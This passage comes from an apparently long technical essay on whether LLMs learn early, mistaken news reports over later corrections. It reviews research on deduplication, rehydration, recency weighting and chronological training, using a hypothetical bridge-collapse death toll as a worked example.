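
semantic entropy ≈ −(1/V) Σ log P(group).

Here P(group) is the total probability of the sampled answers in a group. "Twelve" and "12 people" would fall into the same group, so they would not count as a disagreement. The researchers tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, without giving them any text to consult.

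| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Temporal | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Disputable | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more internal conflict on changeable and disputed facts than on static ones. The table only partly supports this. Four of the six comparisons with static facts go in the expected direction, and most of the differences are small. Llama-2 scored lower on changeable facts than on static ones, and Qwen2 scored slightly lower on disputed facts than on static ones.

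High entropy can also occur when a model has not learned the answer. Without supplied text, the three models answered only 7 to 13 per cent of the static and temporal questions correctly, so much of the variation in their answers may have come from guessing. The paper found that semantic entropy did not track the number of edits to a fact. In the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), a co-author of the paper, says that the results show a need for new measures of internal conflict. The same project found that supplied text changed the models' answers less often for changeable facts.

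The biographies in *Where Knowledge Collides* are better evidence than real events that a model learns conflicting versions from conflicting documents, because the researchers controlled exactly which versions the model was trained on. When a model gives varying answers about a real event, that may be a reason to check the fact, but it cannot show that the model learned two versions from the news.

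### Whether later training repairs the answer

Premise 4 is that nothing else in training undoes the effect of repetition. A preference for careful writing or reliable sources could undo some of it during pretraining. Further training could also change what a model has learned, depending on what the new text contains.

Tian and Rizoiu tested this with false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After they trained Qwen models further on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries worked much better. In models that had learned from true and false statements together, the case closest to a corpus with both reports and corrections, this training brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8 per cent.

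Models that gave correct answers after correction had not always fully recovered. The researchers also had the models play a game in which a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the models' earlier training. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program picked it in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The program picked the true capital in 88.4 per cent of games with models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals, and in 82.7 per cent with corrected models that had learned both versions side by side.

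Targeted training can therefore change a model's belief, so premise 4 is false as a general statement. But developers can correct an error this way only if they know about it. They might do so for the death toll of a famous attack, but are less likely to for a minor detail of a local accident.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) provides some evidence on how ordinary, post-trained models handle obscure corrections. Gracia studied errors in European Union laws that the EU had later corrected in official notices. Of the 2,082 corrections that could be checked against a public legal dataset, 1,989 were missing, and the dataset still contained the original errors. Gracia then asked five post-trained models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected laws.

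The models gave neither version in 57 per cent of the 295 answers. When they gave one, it was the wrong version 45 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 60 per cent. Only one answer stated that the model did not know. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

These results show that post-training had not reliably taught the models the corrected law. But a model that picked between the two versions at random would score about the same, so the results do not show that the models had learned the errors from repetition. Gracia also found that a model trained on the legal collection that includes this dataset preferred the erroneous texts no more than the model it was built from did. The findings also call for caution because Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, and because an AI model made nearly all the judgments about which version an answer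 matched.

A further test suggests that the models lacked a way to tell which version was the correction. When Gracia showed them both versions of a passage without labels, they picked the corrected one 53 per cent of the time. When each version came with its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99 per cent of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so it is still unknown whether labels in a training corpus would have a similar effect.

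## Deduplication as a remedy

Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text from a corpus before training. It looks like a natural remedy for first-wave errors because so much early reporting is copied. In the Boston tweets about the girl, leaving out retweets lowered the ratio of false tweets to corrections from 44 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Developers already deduplicate most large corpora, but they do it to save computing time and to make models less likely to reproduce their training text word for word.

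Its effect on a mistaken story depends on what a method treats as a duplicate and which copy it keeps.

### How the methods find duplicates

*Exact deduplication* removes documents whose text is identical. A program computes a hash of each document, a short number that is always the same for the same text, and keeps one document per hash. The method takes little compute, but changing one comma produces a different hash. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a corpus of news sentences. One copy of an item began with the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and another with "(AP)", so an exact method keeps both even though the rest of the text is identical.

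*Substring deduplication* finds long passages that occur in more than one place. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a program can find them in a single pass. When two documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, they cut the shared passage from one and kept the rest of that document.

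*Near-duplicate deduplication* compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. The usual algorithm is MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl dumps. Their version works as follows:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words. "Twelve people died when the bridge collapsed" contains three such runs, starting at "Twelve", "people" and "died".
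2. Define the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together.
3. Apply a hash function to every run in a document and keep only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is *s*.
4. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, and divide the 112 results into 14 groups of eight.
5. Count two documents as duplicates if all eight results agree in at least one group.
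6. Join linked documents into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.
7. Keep one document from each cluster, chosen at random.

All eight results in a group agree with probability s⁸, so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

This gives 56 per cent for documents with a similarity of 0.7, 92 per cent at 0.8 and 98.8 per cent at 0.85. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, which makes the threshold sharper but takes more computation. They also checked each match by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

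*Meaning-based deduplication* can match texts that have few words in common. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a project to train a model on manufacturing text, ran MinHash and then a meaning-based method called SemDeDup. A small language model converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers grouped these lists into 1,000 clusters and removed documents that lay within a set distance of another in the same cluster.

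The table shows what each method should do to three kinds of crisis report. The last column assumes that the crawls captured the article both before and after the editor changed it.

| Method | Wire story on 200 sites | Independent rewrite | Article updated in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Removes only copies with identical text | Keeps it | Keeps both versions |
| Substring | Cuts the shared passages from the extra copies | Keeps it, except for long shared quotations | Cuts the unchanged passages from one version |
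| Near-duplicate | Keeps about one copy | Keeps it | Keeps one version if the changes are small |
| Meaning-based | Keeps about one copy | May remove it | Probably keeps one version |

If a correction only changes the toll from "twelve" to "seven", the text before and after that word is identical in both versions. When each of these passages is longer than 50 tokens, substring deduplication cuts both from one version and leaves only the number. The other version stays whole, and chance determines whether it gives the right toll.

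### The bridge example without copies

In the bridge example, 600 of the 800 documents that give the toll as twelve are copies of three wire stories, and 60 of the 200 that give it as seven are copies of one wire story. Perfect near-duplicate removal would keep one copy of each story.

| Death toll | Before | Wire stories kept | Written independently | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve (first-wave error) | 800 | 3 | 200 | 203 |
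| Seven (correction) | 200 | 1 | 140 | 141 |

Deduplication lowers the ratio from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, the probability of twelve falls from 80 to 59 per cent, so the wrong figure is still the more probable one.

The improvement is still large. Before deduplication, the corpus would need 601 more documents with the correct toll, seven, to make it the most common figure. Afterwards it would need 63. Deduplication also reduces how much the early reports must disagree for seven to be the most common. If the mistaken documents were split evenly between wrong tolls, the original corpus would need at least five different wrong tolls, while the deduplicated corpus would need only two.

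The remaining imbalance comes from independent rewriting. Two hundred reporters or editors wrote their own articles with the wrong toll, perhaps all from the same police statement. Near-duplicate methods are not meant to remove such articles, since most independently written texts on the same subject contain different information. Deduplication also does not remove Shahanaghi's copycat effect when an outlet repeats a rival's claim in its own words.

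For large models, independent rewrites may have nearly the same effect as copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied the parameter changes that individual texts would cause during training. In small models, texts caused similar changes when they shared words. As models became more capable, the changes depended more on meaning, so a text and its translation, for example, had more similar effects. Deduplication by wording may therefore leave much of the repetition that affects a large model. The study measured how well models predict text, not which facts they recall.

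Meaning-based deduplication could remove the rewrites, but it could also remove every article with the correct death toll. An article reporting twelve deaths in the collapse is very similar in meaning to one reporting seven, so a loose enough threshold would put both kinds in one group of near-identical documents. If a pipeline kept only one of the 344 remaining documents, chosen at random, it would keep one with the wrong toll 59 per cent of the time. A strict threshold would avoid this but would leave most of the rewrites in place.

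### Which version survives

The same problem can arise with MinHash, because an article and its corrected version are often near-duplicates. Suppose an editor changes "twelve" to "seven" once in a 500-word article. The article has 496 runs of five words, and the change affects five of them. The two versions share 491 of 501 distinct runs, a similarity of 98 per cent. The table applies FineWeb's formula to this case and to two larger revisions, assuming that no run occurs twice in an article.

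| Change to a 500-word article | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| One word changed and 100 words added at the end | 82% | 95% |
| Second half rewritten | 33% | 0.2% |

A pipeline with these settings would keep both versions of a heavily rewritten article but only one version of an article in which an editor quietly fixed a number. Near-duplicate detection is partly meant to ignore small factual differences. In C4, the corpus filtered from Common Crawl, Lee and colleagues found a near-duplicate pair of flight advertisements with different countries, airports and numbers of flights per week. Treating these as one text is sensible for advertisements made from a template.

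FineWeb's pipeline chooses the surviving copy at random, which tends to preserve the existing imbalance. If 200 sites carry the mistaken version of a wire story and 60 carry the corrected version, and all 260 copies fall in one cluster, the pipeline keeps the mistaken version 77 per cent of the time. The choice makes little difference in the bridge example, where hundreds of other documents remain, but for a local accident that only a wire agency covered, it determines which toll appears in the corpus. A single surviving document is probably too little for a model to learn either toll reliably.

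Deduplicating from the newest text to the oldest seems better, since corrections come later. The best-known example is RedPajama-V2, a corpus built from 84 Common Crawl dumps. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a dump from 2023 and worked back to 2014, marking each document whose text had already appeared in a newer dump. However, they marked only exact duplicates, which give the same death toll whichever copy is kept. The mistaken and corrected versions of an article differ by at least a word, so this step keeps both. The corpus also comes with MinHash signatures for finding near-duplicates, but its users have to decide how to apply them.

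Penedo and colleagues combined MinHash with the newest-first order in an early attempt at FineWeb. If a 2020 dump contained the mistaken article and a 2023 dump contained the corrected one, this would normally have removed the mistaken one. But a dump's date is when a crawler visited the page, so an uncorrected reprint that a crawler found on a small site in 2023 counts as newer than a corrected article from a 2021 dump. Within one dump, the choice of which copy to keep was still random.

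Some recent pipelines rank copies to decide which to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplicating all the model's pretraining sources together in three steps: exact hashing, MinHash, and a final comparison that counts the edits between two texts. When two documents match, the pipeline removes the lower-ranked one, based on source priority, quality and fixed rules for ties. The report does not list publication date among the criteria. Source priority could favour corrections if developers ranked a news agency's own site above sites that reprint its stories, because the agency is more likely to correct its own page. This would not help if both versions came from the agency's site.

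### Memorisation and belief

The best-known evidence for deduplication concerns *verbatim memorisation*, a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Lee and colleagues measured the amount of duplication in four existing datasets, including some whose makers had already tried to remove it.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate training documents | Training tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
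|---|---|---|
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

RealNews had the most duplicates, largely because many sites publish the same article with slightly different formatting. Its makers had looked for duplicates by comparing only the first 100 characters of each article, so they missed copies with a different dateline.

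The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and one on each of two deduplicated versions. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the training data, the share was 1.93 per cent for the original corpus, 0.19 per cent for the version with near-duplicates removed and 0.14 per cent for the version with repeated substrings removed.

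Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the same three models with a stricter method. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 3.6 per cent of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in that corpus, and the model trained after substring removal reproduced 1.2 per cent. Deduplication stopped helping for passages repeated more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect it missed many copies of the most repeated passages, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes is imperfect.

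A story that hundreds of sites carry falls in the range where the benefit disappeared. But very frequent passages on the web are often templates and legal notices, so the result may not apply to news. Counts of exact repetitions also understate exposure because they miss near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10 per cent of the sequences repeated 32 times in the Pile had more than 32 additional near-copies. These near-copies may account for some of the memorisation that researchers attribute to exact copies.

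Removing even some of the duplicates should reduce copying. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that the rate at which models regenerate a passage rises more than proportionally with the number of copies in the training data. Halving the number of copies should therefore cut that rate by more than half.

These results don't show how deduplication affects what a model believes. A model can answer "twelve" without being able to reproduce any article about the bridge. It could also complete a memorised news story with "twelve" when given the opening paragraph, but answer "seven" when asked directly. The tests above count 50-token passages, whereas a death toll is one or two tokens long. Lee and colleagues say they did not investigate possible harms of deduplication, and mention that question answering from memory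 might suffer.

Studies of fact learning suggest that exact copies contribute less to belief than to memorisation. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved for about 20 exposures to the same text, then levelled off and later fell sharply. With paraphrases, models of 7 billion parameters and above kept improving for about 40 exposures. They also learned facts better from paraphrases when they processed little text between parameter updates. The test questions restated facts from the text as separate statements, and memorised wording was less useful for answering them. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a Llama model fine-tuned on facts about companies became more accurate as the number of paraphrases of each fact increased, though accuracy began to level off at about three.

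If this holds for news, models learn more from the rewrites that deduplication keeps than from the copies it removes. But the evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrases made fact learning worse when models processed much more text between updates. Slocum and colleagues found that repeating a small set of documents was about as effective at implanting plausible false claims as using new documents.

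Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, made the most direct comparison of how deduplication methods affect accuracy on factual questions. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes 30-billion-parameter models trained on versions of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Applying MinHash across the whole collection reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. This raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, from 25.9 to 27.7 per cent, but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 78.8 to 77.9 per cent.

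Removing 84 per cent of the text hardly changed how many factual questions the models answered correctly. But each model trained on only 295 billion tokens, less than 5 per cent of the full collection, so its sample would have contained few of the copies in any case. Penedo and colleagues warn that small training samples hide the effect of duplicates for this reason. Neither question set tests facts that the corpus states wrongly more often than correctly.

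### When removing copies makes a corpus worse

Some repetition is deliberate. The Pile, for example, counts its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues compared the ordinary Pythia model, which fitted text from that month best, with a version trained on a deduplicated Pile. The deduplicated version's perplexity had no sharp minimum in March 2020, and its effective cutoff was earlier. Deduplication had removed the extra copies of the newer text, so older copies of Wikipedia pages from Common Crawl had more influence.

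A developer might try to outweigh first-wave errors by repeating corrected sources, such as an official inquiry's findings, in the training data. If deduplication ran afterwards, it would remove the added copies but leave the independently written errors. The Pythia comparison measured how well the models fitted versions of Wikipedia pages, so it doesn't show that deduplication made any answer less accurate.

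Removing more duplicates can also make a model worse in general. Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash across all of FineWeb's dumps, from newest to oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90 per cent of the oldest dumps. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350-billion-token samples of what remained, scored little better on standard benchmarks than models trained without deduplication. When the researchers instead deduplicated each dump separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got clearly better scores.

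To find out why, they examined a dump from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication across dumps had kept, and another on 171 billion tokens recovered from the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later dumps, so when deduplication removes everything from an old dump that also appears in a newer one, much of what remains is low quality.

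Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. They also tried keeping one document per web address across all dumps, which would leave only one version of an article updated in place. Models trained on that corpus did worse too.

Deduplicating each dump separately helps preserve corrections. If a page gave the wrong toll in one dump and the corrected toll in the next nine, this approach would keep one wrong copy and nine corrected ones. Keeping a single random copy across all ten dumps would have a 10 per cent chance of preserving only the error. But separate deduplication also preserves errors that nobody fixed. If all the pages about the bridge stayed online through five dumps, the corpus would contain 1,015 documents giving the toll as twelve and 705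 giving it as seven, still a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

In practice, corpora contain more copies than their makers intend. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4 that differed only in spacing, and exact duplicates in the RedPajama corpus. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists near-duplicates and paraphrased templates among the texts that survive aggressive deduplication. In the bridge example, a pipeline that missed one wire copy in ten would leave about 260 documents giving the figure as twelve and 146 giving it as seven, a ratio of 1.8 to 1.

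### Methods that use the number of copies

Since the FineWeb experiments, several projects have treated the number of copies as useful information. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, keeps one document from each MinHash cluster and then repeats some documents according to how many duplicates they had, a step called "rehydration". Deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others, but rehydration also helped the languages that had gained little from deduplication.

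Rehydration could undo much of the benefit for crisis reporting. If it restored all the wire copies in the bridge example, the ratio would return to 4 to 1, and partial restoration would put it between 1.4 to 1 and 4 to 1. Having many copies may be a sign of quality for most web pages, but for a breaking story it may only reflect how many sites subscribe to a news agency.

Wang and colleagues chose a rule that keeps several copies of moderately common text and very few of the most common. They split documents into lines or sentences and counted each one across the corpus. For a sentence of L characters that occurs C times, the number of copies to keep is

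T = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512),

rounded up. For sentences of 512 characters or more, the last factor is zero and T is 1. The value 0.97 is a setting that determines how quickly the rule reduces common text. A 128-character sentence keeps 9 copies if it occurs 20 times, 8 if it occurs 60 times and 1 if it occurs 200 times.

On FineWeb-Edu, models trained with this rule after MinHash averaged 52.9 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 per cent when the researchers kept one copy of each sentence and 51.5 per cent after MinHash alone. On Natural Questions, they scored 28.1 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent under the one-copy rule. The averages are close, and substring deduplication came within 0.1 points of the new rule.

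Applied directly to the bridge example, the rule would slightly favour the correction. Suppose each of the three early wire stories has 200 copies and gives the toll in its own 128-character sentence. The rule would keep one copy of each of those sentences, and eight copies of the corresponding sentence from the correction's 60 copies. Together with the independent articles, that leaves 203 statements of the wrong toll and 148 of the right one, still about 1.4 to 1.

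This result depends on the correction being worded differently from the early stories. Before counting sentences, Wang and colleagues replace numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder, so sentences that differ only in their dates or prices count as the same text. "The collapse killed 12 people" and "The collapse killed 7 people" would therefore count as copies. The rule keeps the copies that come first by document identifier, not by date. If the correction reused a sentence from one of the early stories and changed only the number, the 260 copies would form one group, and the one copy kept could give either toll.

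A pipeline could avoid this by storing more information about what it removes, as Idahl and colleagues did for their academic web pages. Their records include how often crawlers captured each text, so developers can sample texts by frequency without storing every copy. For news, similar records would let a developer choose to keep the later version of an article. But exact matching still would not link the corrected article to a reprint on another site that still has the error.

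## Recency weighting as a remedy

A correction comes after the mistake it corrects, so a developer who can't tell which of two conflicting reports is right could favour the later one. *Recency weighting* is any method that gives newer text more influence on training than older text. Researchers study it mainly as a way to keep models up to date, so most experiments test facts that changed, such as who coaches a team, rather than facts that the press first got wrong.

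### Four methods and the dates they need

- *Age-based sampling* draws newer documents more often. The developer gives each document a weight that falls with its age, and a document with twice the weight appears in training twice as often on average.
- *Chronological training* changes the order and not the amount. Developers normally shuffle a corpus, but here the model processes the oldest text first and the newest last. Later training partly overwrites earlier training, so the newest text has the most effect on the finished model.
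- A *recent window* drops everything older than a set age, such as five years.
- *Date labels* leave the amount and the order alone. Each document starts with its date, for example "year: 2014", and the model learns to predict text for a given date. The label does not itself favour newer text. Somebody has to put a recent date in the question.

Restricting the corpus to recent documents would rarely help with the bridge. With a five-year window, a corpus built in the first five years after the collapse contains both the early reports and the corrections, still at 4 to 1. A corpus built in the next 200 days contains only the corrections, and one built after that contains neither.

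All four methods require the date each document was written. Crawl dates are a poor substitute, because new dumps contain a lot of old text.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used news articles with a date in the web address or the page's code. This is feasible for news but leaves out pages that have neither. Dates on older material can also be wrong. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, treats a printed work's catalogue date as a claim that someone has to audit.

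Articles corrected in place are a further problem. If an editor changes "twelve" to "seven" and the page keeps its original publication date, the correction gets the same weight as the mistake.

### The bridge example with a half-life

A simple rule for age-based sampling halves a document's weight for every half-life of age. For a document that is *a* days old at the time of training, and a half-life of *h* days,

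weight = 2^(−a/h).

If the corrections appear *d* days after the early reports, each one counts 2^(d/h) times as much as an early report. The ratio of wrong to right in the bridge example becomes

4 / 2^(d/h).

The age of the collapse cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether the developer trains the model one year or twenty years later. The table treats all the corrections as appearing on the same day.

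| Half-life | Ratio, corrections after 200 days | Ratio, corrections after 3 days | Weight of ten-year-old text, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Equal |
| Two years | 3.3 to 1 | 3.99 to 1 | 1/32 |
| One year | 2.7 to 1 | 3.98 to 1 | About 1/1,000 |
| 100 days | 1 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | About 1/100 billion |

Under frequency matching, a two-year half-life lowers the probability of a toll of twelve only from 80 to 77 per cent. A 100-day half-life makes the two tolls equally probable, but 10 trillion tokens of ten-year-old text would then have about as much influence as 100 tokens written today. The model would learn almost nothing about the past except what recent authors repeat.

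If early reports outnumber corrected ones 4 to 1, recency weighting can balance them only with a half-life of half the delay before the correction. For corrections that arrive after three days, the half-life would be a day and a half, and text only a month old would count about a millionth as much as new text. The method therefore suits slow corrections and is useless for fast ones. WHO took almost 21 months to call COVID-19 airborne, and with a two-year half-life, text written after that change would count about 1.8 times as much as text from March 2020. The accusation against Sunil Tripathi was discredited overnight, so no practical half-life would give the tweets withdrawing it much more weight than the tweets that made it.

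Recency weighting works better after deduplication. Removing the wire copies leaves 203 documents that give the early death toll of twelve and 141 that give the corrected toll of seven. With a one-year half-life, the 141 corrections count as much as 206 early reports, which is just enough to put seven ahead. This half-life still cuts the weight of ten-year-old text by a factor of about 1,000. That is a large loss for the sake of correcting one death toll, though a developer could limit the weighting to news.

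Recency weighting also increases the weight of late repetitions of the error. Suppose that 80 of the 800 mistaken documents are anniversary articles, written a year after the collapse from old clippings. With a 100-day half-life, each of them counts about 12.5 times as much as an early report and three times as much as a correction. The weighted ratio of mistaken to correct documents is then 2.2 to 1 instead of level. If most anniversary articles give the settled figure, the weighting favours the correction.

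### Experiments on sampling and recent windows

The largest test of age-based sampling is *TiC-LM*, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 114 monthly Common Crawl dumps. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the May 2013 dump, then updated it month by month until July 2024. In some runs each update used only the new month's text, while in others it also included text from earlier months, a practice called replay.

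The table shows how much the loss per token exceeded that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.01 means each token is about 1 per cent less probable.

| Text used in each monthly update | Extra loss on earlier months | Extra loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|
| Current month only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half current month, half earlier months | 0.007 | 0.007 |
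| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |

Updating on new text alone made the model forget older text, while an even split between new and old did nearly as well as possible on both. The best mixture varied by subject. Replaying old text made the model worse at predicting documentation for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016, because much of that text was older than the library. Replay helped with NumPy, which is much older. A single half-life for a whole corpus would therefore suit some subjects and harm performance on others.

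One version came close to the half-life rule. It took half of each update from the current month and a quarter from the ten months before it, then halved the share again for each earlier group of ten months. On Wikipedia text that had changed since the previous version, this model's extra loss was 0.046, compared with 0.057 for a model that drew equally from every month. But a simpler mixture, with 70 per cent from the current month and the rest spread evenly over the past, also scored 0.046 and did at least as well on most of the other tests.

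This Wikipedia test is the part of *TiC-LM* most relevant to corrections, but it would miss the correction in the bridge example. The changed text includes new articles, updates and rewording as well as corrected mistakes, and Li and colleagues scored only its proper nouns. A death toll is a number, so changing it from "twelve" to "seven" would not affect the score.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained two models for each of a series of cutoff years, one on all the text in FineWeb up to the cutoff and the other on only the last five years of it. They measured each model's perplexity on text from the following year, taken from FineWeb, the biomedical database PubMed and the preprint server arXiv. They repeated the comparison with five training recipes.

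The five-year window usually gave lower perplexity on FineWeb and PubMed, but made no clear difference on arXiv. Thomas and colleagues also continued training the models on small samples from single years. The most recent year always gave the best predictions of the next year's text for PubMed, and did so in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. They suggest sampling text less often as it ages, rather than discarding it.

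These results concern newer text in general. The same paper finds that web documents have grown longer, their mix of subjects has shifted, and more of them have looked machine-written since ChatGPT's release. Any of these trends could give the five-year window an advantage even if the data contained no corrected facts.

The earlier *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and found that they did worse when their pretraining text and test data came from different periods. Fine-tuning did not make up the difference. This gives some support to premise 4, since it suggests that later training does not automatically repair the effects of an old corpus, but it also concerns the age of text and not its accuracy.

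### Chronological against shuffled training

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 6 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. One was trained on the crawls in shuffled order and the other in date order. The researchers tested both models on 7,167 facts from Wikidata that had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, mostly in sport and awards. A typical question was who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in 2024, and the wrong options included people who had held the job in other years.

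The two models did about equally well on general benchmarks. On the dated facts, the shuffled model did best for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its corpus included crawls from that year. The chronological model did best on recent years and worse on older ones. Each version of it saved at the end of a year's crawls did best on facts from the year before.

Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favours older facts because old pages recur in many crawls. If so, repetition explains part of the lag, and putting the newest text last counteracts it. The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled corpus ran from 2020 to 2024 and the chronological one from 2018 to 2025, so the chronological model was also trained on pages from 2025 that discussed 2024 in retrospect. Chronological training did little for obscure subjects. On questions about 2024 without answer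 options, the chronological model scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

None of these facts corrected an earlier error. A model that gives a team's latest coach might also give the latest death toll, but training in date order can only help if the early and corrected tolls are some distance apart in the training data. If a bridge collapsed in 2018 and the correction came 200 days later, a model trained in date order up to 2025 would process both reports early in its training, followed by years of text about other things.

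An experiment with invented people comes closer to a real correction. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) generated 25,000 biographies with 1,000 records each, dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers and some other details changed. They trained models with 110 million to 682 million parameters on these records, either in date order or shuffled. Models trained in date order were accurate on the latest years but forgot the earlier ones, while those trained on shuffled records did reasonably well on every year.

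Zhao and Zhu then changed individual facts. In one example, a model had learned that a person worked at Google in 2020, and they trained it on a sentence saying that the person worked at PepsiCo that year. They counted the training steps until PepsiCo became more probable than Google. Without dates in the records, the smallest chronological model needed 51 steps and its shuffled counterpart needed 88. Across all model sizes and versions of the corpus, chronological models needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer steps than shuffled models to replace a fact or add a new one.

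Their explanation is that the number of steps depends on how far the new answer is behind and how fast it catches up:

steps ≈ D / (η × A × G).

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, and A is a constant fitted to the data. G is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. The smallest chronological model started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so it caught up sooner.

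Here the old and new answers refer to the same year, just as an early death toll and a corrected one refer to the same collapse. But the researchers chose the fact and trained the model on the new version alone until it replaced the old one. Pretraining doesn't isolate a correction or keep training on it until the model adopts it. The result is therefore better evidence that chronological training would make targeted repairs easier than that it would make them unnecessary.

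### How later facts displace earlier ones

Chronological training relies on forgetting, which happens whether or not the older text was wrong. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the model trained either on the same statement repeatedly or on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

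After the twentieth fact, models taught with repeated statements correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier nineteen, compared with 46 per cent for models taught with varied examples. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact in either style, followed by ten others in either style. Accuracy on the first fact depended almost entirely on the style of the ten that followed. It was 8 or 9 per cent when those ten were taught with repeated statements and 44 to 48 per cent when they were taught with varied examples. The style of the first fact made no clear difference.

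The later facts were about other subjects, so they did not contradict the earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows how unrelated training displaces a fact, which would happen to a correct toll as easily as to a mistaken one. If ordinary web text works like the varied examples, much of the early reporting should survive later training.

The models often retained traces of facts they could no longer use. In 54 cases, a model taught with repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, a plain statement of that fact still kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained from training. A wrong toll might similarly remain in a model that no longer gives it as an answer, and O'Neill and colleagues did not test what would bring it back.

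### Whether a model can tell old knowledge from new

A model that kept both versions of a fact could still give the right answer if it also encoded which one it had learned later. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this information in Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, divided the people into groups (six in the main experiment), and fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about each group in turn.

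The researchers then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for new questions about each alias. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier trained on the activations for some of the aliases distinguished other aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy. After extra fine-tuning, the model itself could give the training stage of an unfamiliar alias with about 80 per cent accuracy.

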